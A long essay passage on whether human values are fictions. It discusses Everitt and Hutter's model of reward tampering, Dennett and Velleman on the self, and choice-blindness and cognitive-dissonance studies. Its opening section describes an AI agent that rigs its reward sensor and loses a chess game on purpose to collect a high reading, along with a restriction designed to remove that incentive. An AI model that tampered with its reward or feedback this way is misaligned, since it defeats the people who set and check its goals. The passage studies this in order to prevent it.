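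In the model, an agent takes one action, *a*, which puts the world in some state *s*. A judge, such as a chess referee, looks at the state and issues a reward of *u\*(s)*. The true utility function, *u\**, gives every state a number for how good it is. The agent doesn't know *u\**, and it sees the judge's reward only through a sensor reading, *r*, which will be wrong if the agent has tampered with the sensor. The state includes the condition of the sensor.

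The agent has two sets of beliefs. One set, *B*, contains its predictions: *B(s | a)* is the probability that the action leads to state *s*, and *B(r | s)* is the probability of the reading *r* in that state. The other set, *C*, concerns what is good: *C(u)* is the probability that *u* is the true utility function. When a reading arrives, the agent takes it at face value. It rules out every *u* that gives the state a different number and scales up the rest in proportion, which produces its new beliefs, *C(u | s, r)*. The value of an action is then

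*V(a)* = Σ *B(s | a)* × *B(r | s)* × *C(u | s, r)* × *u(s)*,

where we add up over all states, readings and utility functions. The agent considers each state and reading that might follow, works out what it would then believe about *u\**, and asks how good the state would be according to those later beliefs.

This agent has as much reason to tamper as one that never had beliefs about values, even though it seems to want what is good and to use reward only as evidence. Once it has seen the reading *r*, it has ruled out every utility function except those on which the state is worth exactly *r*. The expected utility of the state is therefore *r*, and *V(a)* is just the reward the agent expects.

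Everitt and Hutter solve this by restricting the agent's choices. They call an action "consistency preserving" if, in every state it might lead to,

*B(r | s)* = *C(r | s)* for every reading *r*.

The right-hand side is the total probability of all the utility functions that give *s* the value *r*. So the readings that the agent predicts must match the ones it should expect given its beliefs about what is good. For such actions, the agent's later beliefs will on average equal its present ones,

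Σ *B(r | s)* × *C(u | s, r)* = *C(u)*,

where we add up over the readings, and the value of the action simplifies to

*V(a)* = Σ *B(s | a)* × *C(u)* × *u(s)*.

The formula no longer includes the reading, so the agent has no reason to raise it. The agent can still learn from what it sees. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't change your opinion about whether there is any, but seeing the milk should.

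### Losing on purpose

The main example is a chess program that can keep its game level or lose it, and can also rig its sensor. It has two candidate utility functions. Both assign 0 to a level game, but one assigns −1 to a lost game and the other assigns +1. The program correctly treats losing as probably bad, assigning a probability of 2/3 to the first function and 1/3 to the second.

| Action | Reading the program predicts | Value of the action | Consistency preserving? |
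|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the game level, honest sensor | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Lose, honest sensor | +1 with probability 1/3, −1 with probability 2/3 | −1/3 | Yes |
| Lose, sensor stuck at +1 | +1 for certain | 1 | No |

Without the restriction, the program loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to read +1. It predicts that this reading in a lost game would leave "losing is good" as the only possibility, and by that standard it would have done very well. This is like someone who is fairly sure they don't value gambling but takes a pill that makes gambling thrilling, so that they can spend their evenings on something they are certain they value.

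The restriction rules this out because the program predicts a reading of +1 with certainty, while its beliefs about what is good make +1 only one-third likely in a lost game. The program instead keeps the game even, which has the higher value of the two honest actions.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with twenty states, seven levels of reward from −3 to 3, and ten possible utility functions. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at 3. The restricted agent chose only among consistency-preserving actions, and under most settings all of these actions left the sensor accurate.

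The simplified formula follows from the restriction, but the restriction is useful only if three further assumptions hold. *B* and *C* must agree whenever the sensor is honest, because otherwise the restriction could forbid honest actions. At least one action must satisfy the restriction. The sensor must also stay honest unless the agent deliberately tampers with it, or the agent might learn the wrong utility function. Even then, the agent may still tamper, although it has no incentive to. In a level game, for example, the chess program expects a reading of 0 whichever utility function is true, so the restriction would let it use a sensor stuck at 0. The result covers only a single action and a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences to future work.

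Something has to make *B* and *C* agree. In the simulation, the agent worked out *C* from its predictions about two states in which its sensor was known to be accurate. A person would similarly need to know that some of their pleasures were trustworthy, and people who disagree about drugs or the experience machine disagree about which pleasures to trust. A drug user who is already certain that she values the rush satisfies the restriction perfectly, because she predicts the reward that her beliefs about her values lead her to expect.

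Wentworth and Lorell could reply that people don't take every reward at face value. The drug user knows where the rush comes from and can discount it. A chess program that could do the same would ignore the reading from a stuck sensor. It would still rate losing as probably bad, and would value the rigged loss at −1/3, the same as a loss reported by a working sensor. Everitt and Hutter discuss such an agent in an appendix and think it would probably avoid wireheading, but they fear that its designers could rarely specify how each state of the world distorts the reward.

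So Wentworth and Lorell are partly right that beliefs about values can protect people from wireheading, but this works only if people also know which rewards to distrust. Most adults know to distrust the pleasure of heroin, but far fewer think to distrust the pleasure they get when a phone game congratulates them.

Some people already have access to something like free reward. A contributor to LessWrong described a friend who can enter jhanas, very pleasant states of mind that some meditators learn to reach. When someone asked why he didn't do it all the time, he thought about it and later said that pure bliss gets a bit boring and he would rather put the effort into something more meaningful. We would expect roughly this answer from someone who knows where the bliss comes from and cares about other things. But we would also expect boredom if the reward was wearing off, and one meditator's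 account isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

### Programming your own rewards

Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent would try to avoid learning if it ignored its future beliefs and pursued its current best guess about what is good. If its guess changed, it would stop pursuing what it now thinks is good. This design might seem safer, but the agent would be like a lawyer who refuses to try teaching for fear of enjoying it. Everitt and Hutter's restricted agent still judges actions by its later beliefs, so it doesn't have this problem.

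A person who has lost all reward, and has a device for programming new signals, faces a similar choice. The reader who invented this case asked whether you could still treat rewards you had programmed yourself as evidence about your values. This is like asking whether you could learn anything about the squirgle from the video if you had made it.

You could not learn much about your values from a reward you programmed yourself. Suppose a woman is 70 per cent confident that she values music more than gardening, and she programs her brain to give her a thrill from music. She will feel the thrill whether or not she was right, so she should stay at 70 per cent. If she forgets that she programmed it, she may become almost certain without any new evidence.

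Wentworth first gave a practical answer. Most day-to-day planning relies on stored estimates of what matters to us, which would survive for a while without any reward. You would therefore probably use the device to restore something like your old signals, and your friends would encourage you to. Wentworth also advised arranging in advance, if you saw the loss coming, for something to push you to do this. The reader agreed, but still thought that your values would then be determining your rewards, as they sometimes do when we try to make the things we value more rewarding. For example, a runner might save a favourite podcast for the track.

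Wentworth replied with the comparison to a messaging app whose engineers refill a lost database from a cache. He could also have said that the rewards from before the loss still count. If your values are a pattern in the rewards of your whole life, you have values even while you feel nothing, because the earlier rewards still happened. Similarly, burning every copy of the Harry Potter books wouldn't change what happened in them.

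The comparison fails if the cache contains a mistake. Suppose the engineers copy a garbled message from the cache into the empty database. The database is now wrong, because no user wrote that message. But in Wentworth and Lorell's theory, nothing behind the reward signals corresponds to the users.

Suppose the lawyer loses all reward while still practising law and still wrongly believing that they want to. Acting on that belief, they program themselves to feel a thrill at every victory in court, and they are delighted with their work for the next thirty years.

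If the programmed rewards count, the lawyer's values have changed, and a belief that was false has become true. If they don't count, because the lawyer tampered with the signals, then the lawyer still values teaching after thirty happy years in court, and nothing they feel could show otherwise. Everitt and Hutter's model can't settle whether the rewards count, because it assumes that the true utility function never changes. So Wentworth's reply fails for this lawyer. It seems right to count the programmed rewards after thirty years but not after thirty minutes, and the theory has no rule for the cases in between, such as the runner who at first wanted only the podcast and now looks forward to the run.

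## Are the self and its desires fictions too?

Even if a person's values are a fiction, it doesn't follow that the self is one too. Wentworth and Lorell call values fictional because they think nothing physical corresponds to them, but something physical might still correspond to a self. The commenter who brought up hunger strikes thought that values and the self both belong to a story the brain makes up. Several philosophers have said something similar about the self, and a few have said it about beliefs and desires. The best-known argument that the self is a fiction is Dennett's.

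### Call me Gilbert

In his paper on the self as a centre of narrative gravity, Dennett argues that we make sense of what people do by organising it around a single "self", just as a physicist assigns a chair a centre of gravity to predict when it will tip over. He thinks we assign a self to ourselves too, because interpreting oneself is at least as hard as interpreting anyone else.

Dennett argues that your self could be a fictional character without a real self writing it. One objection is that fictional characters have real authors, as Ishmael had Melville. Dennett answers with a thought experiment about a computer that writes novels. The computer isn't conscious and understands nothing, and its designers don't know what it will write. When they switch it on, it prints "Call me Gilbert", followed by what looks like Gilbert's autobiography. Readers can interpret the book like any other,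 although no self wrote it.

Dennett then gives the computer wheels and a television camera, and the story begins to follow what happens to the robot. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, the next chapter has somebody who looks like you hitting Gilbert with one. When the robot is stuck in a closet it calls for help, and after you let it out it sends you a note signed "Love, Gilbert". It is natural by this point to talk about Gilbert, but it would be a mistake to look for him inside the robot. Dennett thinks that our brains likewise produce a life story without knowing it, and that the self is the story's main character.

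Dennett accepts that people have selves. If three people are sitting on a park bench, he says, there are three selves in a row, about equally far from the fountain in front of them. He denies that the self is a part of the brain that a neuroscientist might one day point to, such as a cell in the hippocampus. He also denies that every question about a self has an answer, and that each body must have exactly one self. In his 2016 reply to a critic, he compares selves to dollars, poems and software, which depend on material things but don't consist of any material. Dollars are a reassuring comparison for anyone who fears that a fictional self would make their life unreal, because dollars have real effects on people's lives, including bankruptcy.

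Dennett does think that people exaggerate their own unity. Part of his evidence comes from patients who have had the main connection between the two halves of the brain cut. If such a patient feels a pencil in a bag with the left hand, the information goes to the right half, so the left half, which controls speech, can't name the object. Some patients press the point hard into the palm. Pain signals reach both halves, so the left half now has the information that the object is sharp and can start guessing. Following the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, Dennett suspects that normal minds also consist of partly separate systems that help one another in roundabout ways. This is a reasonable guess, but the surgery might have created this ability instead of revealing it.

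John Updike could settle an open question about his character Rabbit Angstrom by writing another novel about him. Dennett thinks we do the same with our own lives when we reinterpret our memories. If so, the lawyer who says "I never really wanted it" may be settling an open question about their past desires rather than discovering the answer.

Wentworth and Lorell's theory leaves less room for this. The story the lawyer tells now can't change the lawyer's past rewards. A new chapter in that story could settle only what those rewards leave open about the lawyer's values. So even if people partly write their own selves, it doesn't follow that they can write their own values.

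People's stories about themselves also leave a lot out. In *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, Sebo (2013) argues that Dennett only partly realised the potential of his comparison, and that the self is a centre of *psychological* gravity. This seems an improvement for anyone interested in values, because people can care about something for years and never mention it when they describe their lives.

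### A story that comes true

In "The Self as Narrator", which first appeared in 2005 and is included in *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) says that the idea that people create themselves sounds like a trick in which a rabbit pulls itself out of a hat. On his reading of Dennett, there is no rabbit, only a hat that makes it look as though there were one. Velleman accepts most of Dennett's account, but he thinks that the self is real and does create itself.

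His argument depends on the robot being able to say what it will do next, whereas Dennett's robot only reports what has already happened to it. A robot clever enough to send a thank-you note could also say "I'm going into the closet, don't lock the door", and then go in. If it went somewhere else and got stuck, its rescuers would look in the wrong place. So the robot has to keep its story consistent with its actions, either by changing the story to fit what it does or by doing what the story says.

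Velleman imagines that one of the robot's programs is directing it to the supply closet for new batteries, while another is directing it to the library to fetch a book for a professor. If the robot now says "I'm heading for the library", its tendency to make its story true strengthens its inclination to go there and may decide where it goes. That tendency wouldn't be enough if nothing else drew the robot to the library. People do something similar. Someone pottering about the office at the end of the day finally says "I'm going home", and goes partly because they said it.

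In such cases the speaker makes up where they are going, since nothing had settled it until they spoke. What they say is still true, because their description of themselves helps cause what they do. Velleman concludes that we invent ourselves but really are the characters we invent.

He supports this with reports of patients with multiple personalities, who change their walk and handwriting as well as their conversation. If a personality were only a story, we would not expect it to change how the patient walks. According to Velleman, it does so because the patient acts out whichever story she is telling. But these case histories are unreliable evidence. Some psychotherapists told Dennett that one famous patient, Sybil, had invented her personalities with the eager help of her therapist. Dennett came to think this too sceptical, though he still blamed therapy for much of the multiplication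 of personalities.

Velleman also cites a 1987 study by Greenwald and colleagues. The share of participants who predicted they would vote was much higher than average turnout, and those who predicted it did then vote at an above-average rate. That could be because keen voters are more likely to make the prediction. Greenwald and colleagues also compared students they had asked for a prediction with students they hadn't, and found a large difference in turnout. But Smith, Gerber and Orlich repeated the test with a much larger sample in a 2003 paper and found no effect. Everyday promises and resolutions are probably better support for Velleman than the voting research.

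Hiller, in *Why Narratives Can't Create Selves*, objects that stories can't bring selves into existence if there are no real selves to begin with. This would be a serious problem if Velleman thought that a story creates a new inner object, but he denies that "the self" names any one thing. The story changes a human being who already exists. She may become more punctual, for example, by thinking of herself as a punctual person.

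The story also doesn't make her the same person she was last year. *Making sense of ourselves* (2016) argues, against Dennett and others, that self-narratives can't by themselves explain what makes someone the same person over time. Velleman separates that question from the question of how someone understands himself. A man in an identity crisis may say that he no longer knows who he is, but nobody doubts that he is still the same man.

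This applies less to values than to actions, because we can usually make a story about our actions come true by acting on it, but we have much less control over our rewards. Velleman says that thinking of oneself as interested in jazz can be part of being interested in it. But suppose a man tells everyone he loves opera, and buys a season ticket every year to make his life match his story. He has made it true that he goes to the opera, but if he enjoys none of the performances in ten years, Wentworth and Lorell's theory implies that he doesn't value it. Similarly, the lawyer's story about wanting to practise law probably helped to keep them in the job for six years, but it was still false.

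### Lives without a story

Both Dennett and Velleman assume that people tell stories about themselves. Galen Strawson, in *Against Narrativity* (2004), quotes Dennett's claim that we are all "virtuoso novelists" and says it isn't true of himself. He rejects both the descriptive claim that normal people experience their lives as stories and the ethical claim that they need to do so to live well. Jean-Paul Sartre accepted the descriptive claim but thought our storytelling was a kind of bad faith.

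Strawson distinguishes two ways of experiencing oneself. Diachronic people naturally feel that the self they are now was there years ago and will be there years from now. Episodic people don't, although they know that the same human being was there. Strawson, who is Episodic, remembers falling out of a boat and the water rushing up towards him, but he has no sense that this happened to the self that now remembers it. A good memory does not make someone Diachronic. Updike had a powerful memory and still felt that he was always just beginning.

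A Diachronic person is a story-teller only if they also look for some large-scale pattern in their life, and perhaps see it as fitting a familiar type of story, such as a quest. Some writers reply that even making coffee is a narrative, because it requires thinking ahead and doing things in the right order. Strawson answers that this definition makes the claim about human nature trivial.

Strawson's evidence is thin: his own case, his parents and friends, and a list of writers, from Montaigne to Bob Dylan, whom he classifies as Episodic from their work. But one clear exception is enough to refute a claim about everybody. Strawson could be wrong about many things in his own mind, but it is hard to see how he could be wrong about whether his life feels to him like a story. Lukić (2024) replies that Strawson's view limits the narrative theory of identity but is not a valid alternative to it,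 and that may be all a few exceptions can show.

Dennett's comparison of the self to a centre of gravity can still hold despite such exceptions. A chair has a centre of gravity without knowing it, and Strawson's friends can organise what he does around a single self whether or not he does. Velleman's examples hold too, since even Strawson presumably says "I'm going home" and goes. But these are stories about acts as small as making coffee. They show that people act on what they say about themselves, which is much less than being the author of one's life.

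Strawson evidently has values. He says that, so far as he cares about himself, he cares about how he is now. He quotes the Earl of Shaftesbury, who didn't mind being twenty successive selves as long as he kept his "opinion", meaning his general outlook and character. This counts against the commenter's claim that values are part of the brain's story about "you", because someone with no such story can still value things. Wentworth and Lorell's account requires only a human being with a history of rewards.

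An Episodic person may still describe a change of mind differently. Henry James wrote of one of his early books as if another person had written it. A lawyer with James's outlook could say "that lawyer wanted to practise law, and I don't", without admitting a mistake. This description would fail the compression criterion, because the criterion applies to the whole human being, whose rewards from practising law were poor all along.

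Someone who does look back has to rely on memory, and Dennett thinks we retell our lives with little attention to the truth. Strawson thinks this describes some people much better than others. He discusses John Dean, who testified about his conversations with President Nixon before anyone found the tapes of them. The tapes showed Dean had been largely right about where each man stood but often wrong about what they had said. Similarly, the lawyer may remember correctly which kind of work was cheering but be wrong about any particular afternoon.

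### Monks and the fear of death

Buddhists have long taught that there is no lasting self, and many expect this belief to change what people care about. Derek Parfit argued for something similar in 1984. If the person who will die in forty years is not you in any deep sense, then you seem to have less reason to dread that death or to put your own future ahead of other people's.

In "Death and the Self" (2018), Nichols, Strohminger, Rai and Garfield tested whether people who deny the self feel this way. They compared Tibetan Buddhist monastics with lay Tibetans, lay Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus and Westerners. They asked participants about the continuity of the self, their fear of death, and whether they would give up a slightly longer life to extend someone else's. The researchers expected the monastics to be less afraid and more generous.

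The monastics denied the continuity of the self particularly strongly. But they also reported significantly more fear of death than any other group and were the least willing to give up the extra life. The researchers had predicted the opposite on both counts.

A survey like this can't show that denying the self makes people afraid, because monastics differ from other people in many ways and may, for example, think about death more often. A hypothetical choice about extra life is also weak evidence of what someone would do in a hospital, and a monk might want the time for religious practice. The researchers noted that the monastics were not long-term meditators, so they may have learned the doctrine without coming to feel that it was true. Still, the survey is decent evidence against the assumption that people who call the self unreal will stop caring what happens to it, and fear of death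 apparently doesn't depend much on what a person believes about the self.

### Granny wants a beer

Even if selves are abstractions, it seems obvious that people have desires, but eliminative materialists deny it. They think our everyday talk of beliefs and desires, which philosophers call folk psychology, is a bad theory of what goes on in the brain and that we should give it up. Wallace's *Mental Fictionalism* proposes a way to accept their arguments and still talk about beliefs. We can take "Joe believes there is beer in the fridge" to mean that, in the fiction of folk psychology, Joe believes there is beer in the fridge. Nobody has written this fiction down, but Wallace points out that both sides in the debate already regard folk psychology as a theory, and that we can treat a theory as a story about how things are.

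Adam Toon developed a different version in *Mind as Metaphor* (2023). In his view, we talk as if people had representations in their heads, much like the words they speak and write, and this metaphor helps us describe what they do. This version is closer to the example of the shopper whose remark about the number two was really about apples.

The philosopher William Lycan objects to eliminative materialism because he is more certain that Granny wants a beer than he could ever be of a philosophical argument that nobody wants anything. Wallace replies that a fictionalist can agree about Granny, since it is true in the fiction that she wants a beer. She thinks Lycan may feel so certain because we often slip into fictional talk without noticing, as when we say that the sunset is at 7.52. This explains how Lycan could be mistaken, but it gives him no reason to think that he is. Showing that nothing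 in the brain looks like a desire would not be enough to prove him wrong either. If Dennett was right in "Real Patterns", desires can be real without matching any particular brain structure.

Desires are also supposed to explain actions, and fictional desires do this less well. Suppose Granny looks under the sofa because she wants a beer and believes there is one there. Wallace compares this explanation to saying that Jason laughed because Superman got his cape stuck in a phone booth. But Jason laughed because he saw or read a real story about the cape, while Granny didn't need to hear a story about her desire before she got up. Something real in Granny made her look, and a fictionalist has to explain why "she wants a beer" isn't just a rough description of it. Wallace accepts that this part of her account needs more work.

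### Pretending without a mind

The best-known objection to mental fictionalism is that it refutes itself. Fictionalists often explain fiction in terms of pretence. In one of Kendall Walton's examples, children pretend that the bikes in a garage are horses in a corral. But pretending is a mental state. If there are no mental states, nobody pretends anything, and there seems to be no difference between telling a story and stating a fact. Fictionalists about numbers don't have this problem, because people can pretend there are numbers even if there are none.

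Wallace replies that something is certainly happening in those children's brains, but it is so unlike our everyday idea of pretending that the word doesn't refer to it. This brain activity can still be what distinguishes make-believe from sincere speech, and we can go on calling it "pretending" within the fiction. She also gives pretence a smaller role than many fictionalists do, since her version relies on the words "in the fiction" rather than on anyone playing a game.

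This removes the contradiction but leaves a large gap. Someone who denies that the sun literally sets can explain that the earth turns instead. Wallace can't yet say what happens instead of pretending, or how that differs from what happens instead of believing. Until somebody can, it isn't clear what she means by calling folk psychology a fiction.

We might fill the gap by looking at what people do. The children stop treating the bikes as horses when somebody has to cycle home, which shows that they were only playing. But we don't stop treating Granny as someone who wants a beer when something important depends on it. We rely on people's desires when we write wills, propose marriage and sentence criminals. By this test, hermeneutic fictionalism about desires looks false, because people don't seem to be playing. A revolutionary version could still be right, but then we would have to learn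 to play while making the same decisions.

Fictionalism about values doesn't refute itself in this way, because it still allows for real minds that have beliefs about the fiction. But Wentworth and Lorell can't extend their view to everything in the mind, because their definition of values depends on real beliefs about values. A mental fictionalist could still ask whether the lawyer's rewards follow a compact pattern, since rewards are events in the brain, and could call that pattern the lawyer's values. But the lawyer could then have been wrong about those values only in the fiction, because being wrong requires a belief.

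## Do people form values by interpreting their own behaviour?

Wentworth and Lorell think people base their beliefs about their values on reward. Another possibility is that people look back at what they have done, infer what someone who acted that way would have been aiming at, and adopt that aim. The lawyer's six years of fees and long hours would then have been evidence that they wanted to practise law, and might even have helped create that desire.

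### A purpose for the past

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2022), in *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, suggests that people get many of their values by interpreting their own behaviour. Newborn babies have reflexes, hunger, pain and an interest in faces, which push their behaviour in certain directions, but they have no ambitions or principles. As they grow up, they interpret their behaviour as if it came from a single coherent agent, and ask what that agent would have been trying to do. They then adopt the answer as a goal and pursue it more deliberately. The new goal produces new behaviour, which they can interpret in turn. They also infer goals from what their parents and leaders do, and adopt some of them.

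One of his examples is the fear of death. People avoid pain, illness, being trapped and being alone, and death looks like an extreme version of all of these. Someone looking for one purpose behind all this avoidance might well conclude that it is to stay alive. This would help explain how evolution produced creatures that want not to die, even though it couldn't encode the concept of death in a genome. Another example is money, which people first seek for what it buys. After years of saving, some may conclude that they value money for its own sake.

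Benson-Tilsen calls this the FIAT hypothesis, for "Fictitious Imputed Adopted Telos", where "telos" means purpose. The coherent agent is fictitious because at first there is only a collection of drives and habits. But once someone adopts the agent's goal, it guides what they do. This resembles Velleman's narrator, who makes a story true by acting it out, except that here the story begins with what the person has already done. Wentworth and Lorell use "fiction" differently. They think values remain fictional for as long as a person has them, whereas in the FIAT hypothesis only the first stage is fictional.

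Benson-Tilsen admits that it may be presumptuous to call this a hypothesis, because it is hard to distinguish from other explanations. Some of those explanations make different predictions. Someone who only wants to look generous should give less when nobody is watching, while someone who has adopted generosity as a goal should keep giving as much. But sometimes the explanations are compatible. People who keep putting money into a failing business may be treating their past investment as a sign that the business matters to them, or they may just be biased towards finishing what they started. Both could be right, because evolution might have given people that bias for having much the same effect as adopting a goal.

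The most important rival explanation is that people discover values they already have. Suppose you notice that you keep stopping to look at bridges, and you decide to learn about engineering. You may have invented an interest that makes sense of your behaviour, or you may have found one that was already there. Benson-Tilsen lists discovery among the explanations he can't easily distinguish from his own.

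He also leaves open how people choose between interpretations. Babies pay special attention to snakes and spiders but don't clearly fear them, while many adults do. Perhaps children conclude that anything they look at so much must be dangerous. Benson-Tilsen asks why they don't conclude that spiders are good to eat, or that human faces are dangerous, since babies look at those a lot too. This is the same problem as with the woman who always chooses tea, except that now she has to interpret herself. Without a rule for choosing between interpretations, the hypothesis can explain almost any value after the fact.

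### One dollar or twenty

The psychologist Daryl Bem had proposed something similar in the 1960s, as Benson-Tilsen acknowledges. According to Bem's self-perception theory, people learn about their own attitudes partly as they learn about other people's, by observing what they do and in what circumstances. For example, a man asked whether he likes brown bread may reply that he must, since he is always eating it. Bem thought people rely on such inferences mainly when their inner feelings are weak or ambiguous.

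His best-known evidence comes from reinterpreting an experiment that Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959. Students spent an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs. The experimenters then paid them either 1 or 20 dollars to tell the next student that the tasks were enjoyable. Students who got 1 dollar later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who got 20. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. Being paid 20 dollars gave students a good excuse for what they said, but being paid 1 dollar did not, so the students who got 1 dollar reduced their discomfort by changing their minds about the tasks.

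Bem described the experiment to other students and asked them to guess how much one participant had enjoyed the tasks. They guessed that a man who got 1 dollar had enjoyed the tasks more than a man who got 20. These observers had no discomfort to reduce. Presumably they thought 20 dollars was enough to explain why a man would praise the tasks, but 1 dollar wasn't. Bem argued that the original participants could have reasoned about themselves in the same way.

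This clever result shows only that self-perception *could* have produced the original one. It also doesn't favour invention over discovery, because the man who is always eating brown bread probably does like it, and his inference is a sensible way of finding out. The FIAT hypothesis also requires that the conclusion change what the person goes on to do.

For that step, Benson-Tilsen cites the "foot-in-the-door" effect. In an experiment Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published in 1966, about 17 per cent of Californian householders agreed to have a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawn. Among those earlier asked to display a small sign about safe driving, about three-quarters agreed. But nearly half also agreed among those earlier asked to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful. If these people drew a conclusion from having signed, it might have been that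 they were the sort of people who help good causes, but it can't have been that they cared about road safety.

Benson-Tilsen points out that sometimes the opposite happens, and a good deed leaves people feeling entitled to do something worse. The hypothesis would be more convincing if it predicted when each effect occurs.

### The wrong photograph

Researchers can test how much people rely on their past behaviour by misleading them about it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. Sometimes the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

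Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. Including everyone who later claimed to have suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. People were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different. Johansson and colleagues call this failure choice blindness.

Most participants then explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Those features can't have been the reasons for their choice. Psychologists call such sincere but false explanations confabulations. Independent raters found the explanations for the wrong face as detailed, emotional and confident as those people gave for their real choices.

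Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation, on which confabulation is normal and we need special evidence before we believe anyone's account of their reasons. This goes too far, because a false explanation can sound just like a true one without both being invented. A few participants also gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn, so something about why they had chosen was still guiding what they said.

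Most of us have no lasting values about strangers' faces, so it may not be surprising that people lose track of these choices. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect with jam and tea. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. This result is harder to explain if people learn from reward, because anyone who tastes the wrong jam gets a new reward from it. Participants apparently paid more attention to what they thought they had chosen than to what they were tasting.

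### Arguing for the other side

Moral opinions seem more likely to reflect what people value. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some people saw general principles and others saw current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime. A slip of paper carrying some of the statements then peeled off the form without the participant noticing. The same statements were printed underneath, but two now had the opposite meaning, so someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor email appeared to have agreed that they should.

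The experimenter asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them. People corrected slightly less than half the reversals, and 69 per cent missed at least one. Three raters who didn't know which answers had been reversed judged that 53 per cent of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing. People were more likely to notice a reversal when they had agreed or disagreed more strongly with the statement, but they still failed to correct about a third of the reversed ratings of 1 or 9.

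Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that these people had no real opinions, because it would imply that about half of Swedes have no views on the most prominent moral issues in their country. A simpler explanation is that the participants trusted the form. If your own questionnaire shows that you agreed with something a few minutes ago, that is normally excellent evidence that you did. Someone misled by a false record may describe a view she doesn't hold, but it doesn't follow that she makes up all her views. So accepting a false record is compatible with both discovering values and inventing them.

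Hall and colleagues raise a better objection to the view that people discover their values. If people had gut feelings about these issues, defending the side opposite their own should have felt wrong. Wentworth and Lorell could reply that reading a sentence on a clipboard produces only a faint reward signal, and that people would feel something much stronger if they learned that the police had read their email. That is plausible, but it means that people often form their stated moral opinions with little influence from reward signals.

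People may later return to their original opinions, in which case the experiment has changed only what they say for a few minutes. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked Swedish students to rate 12 policies on a tablet, including whether all schoolchildren should get free help with homework. The tablet moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale before the students reviewed them. All the students had to read out and confirm the answers, and half also had to explain them. They all rated the policies again a few minutes later and about a week later, before the researchers told them about the trick.

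The 140 students corrected about half the false answers. In both groups, attitudes moved towards the false answers and were still different a week later, and the change was considerably larger among students who had explained themselves. A second experiment with 232 participants gave the same results. People with better analytical skills corrected more of the false answers, but people more involved in politics did not. In his doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg reports further studies near real elections and again finds that confabulated reasoning plays an important part.

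These experiments are the best evidence in the choice-blindness research for something like the FIAT hypothesis. The students interpreted an answer they had never given, so they had no reasons for it to discover, yet their interpretation affected what they believed a week later. The group that only confirmed its answers shifted too, so believing that a view is already theirs seems to be enough to move people towards it.

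But a week is a short time, and a student is unlikely to learn in an ordinary week that they were wrong about free homework help. The effect may also depend on the subject. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) studied whether people come to prefer a face after accepting it as their choice, in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. According to Strandberg and colleagues, the preference appeared soon afterwards but had gone a week later.

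### Does choosing something make people like it?

In choice-blindness experiments, researchers mislead people about what they chose, but researchers have also tested whether real choices change preferences. Jack Brehm published the first such experiment in 1956. He asked women to rate household appliances, let them choose one of two as a gift, and asked them to rate everything again. On average, they rated the appliance they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower. For half a century, psychologists treated this "spreading" of the ratings as good evidence that people adjust their preferences to fit their choices.

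In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that spreading would occur even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose everyone rates a toaster and a blender at 7, but these ratings are imprecise. For half of them, accurate ratings would be 8 for the toaster and 6 for the blender, and for the other half the reverse. Each person chooses the appliance they like more. If they rate both again and the errors average out, the appliances they chose will average 8 and the ones they rejected 6. Everyone likes exactly what they liked before, but the gap has grown from 0 to 2 because their choices reflected preferences that the first ratings didn't capture.

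Researchers can deal with this problem by asking a second group to give both ratings before choosing. In the example, this group's ratings will show the same gap of 2 before its members have chosen anything. A larger gap in the group that chose between the ratings would be evidence that choosing changes preferences. Chen and Risen found that spreading occurred even in people who chose last, so the older studies had overestimated the effect or possibly created it.

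Another solution is to prevent preferences from guiding the choice. In a 2010 experiment by Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan, people thought they were choosing between holiday destinations whose names flashed up too quickly to read. The screen never showed the names, so the choices were blind. People still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destinations they believed they had picked, but not to those they thought a computer had picked for them. In 2012, Sharot and other colleagues reported that ordinary choices between destinations still affected people's ratings two and a half to three years later.

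In 2021, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined 43 studies that avoid the problem Chen and Risen identified and found a moderate average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Doubts about the older research remain. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, a plan for a study of cultural differences, uses data from another kind of experiment partly because of concerns about this kind.

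So choosing probably changes preferences a little. The blind choices are evidence that people invent some preferences rather than discover them, because people can't learn what they prefer from a choice that their preferences didn't influence. But the people in these studies chose between things they liked about equally, and there may be no correct answer about which of two such things someone values more. Even a theory on which people discover their values should therefore allow for some invention in these cases.

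### Five minutes in favour of higher fees

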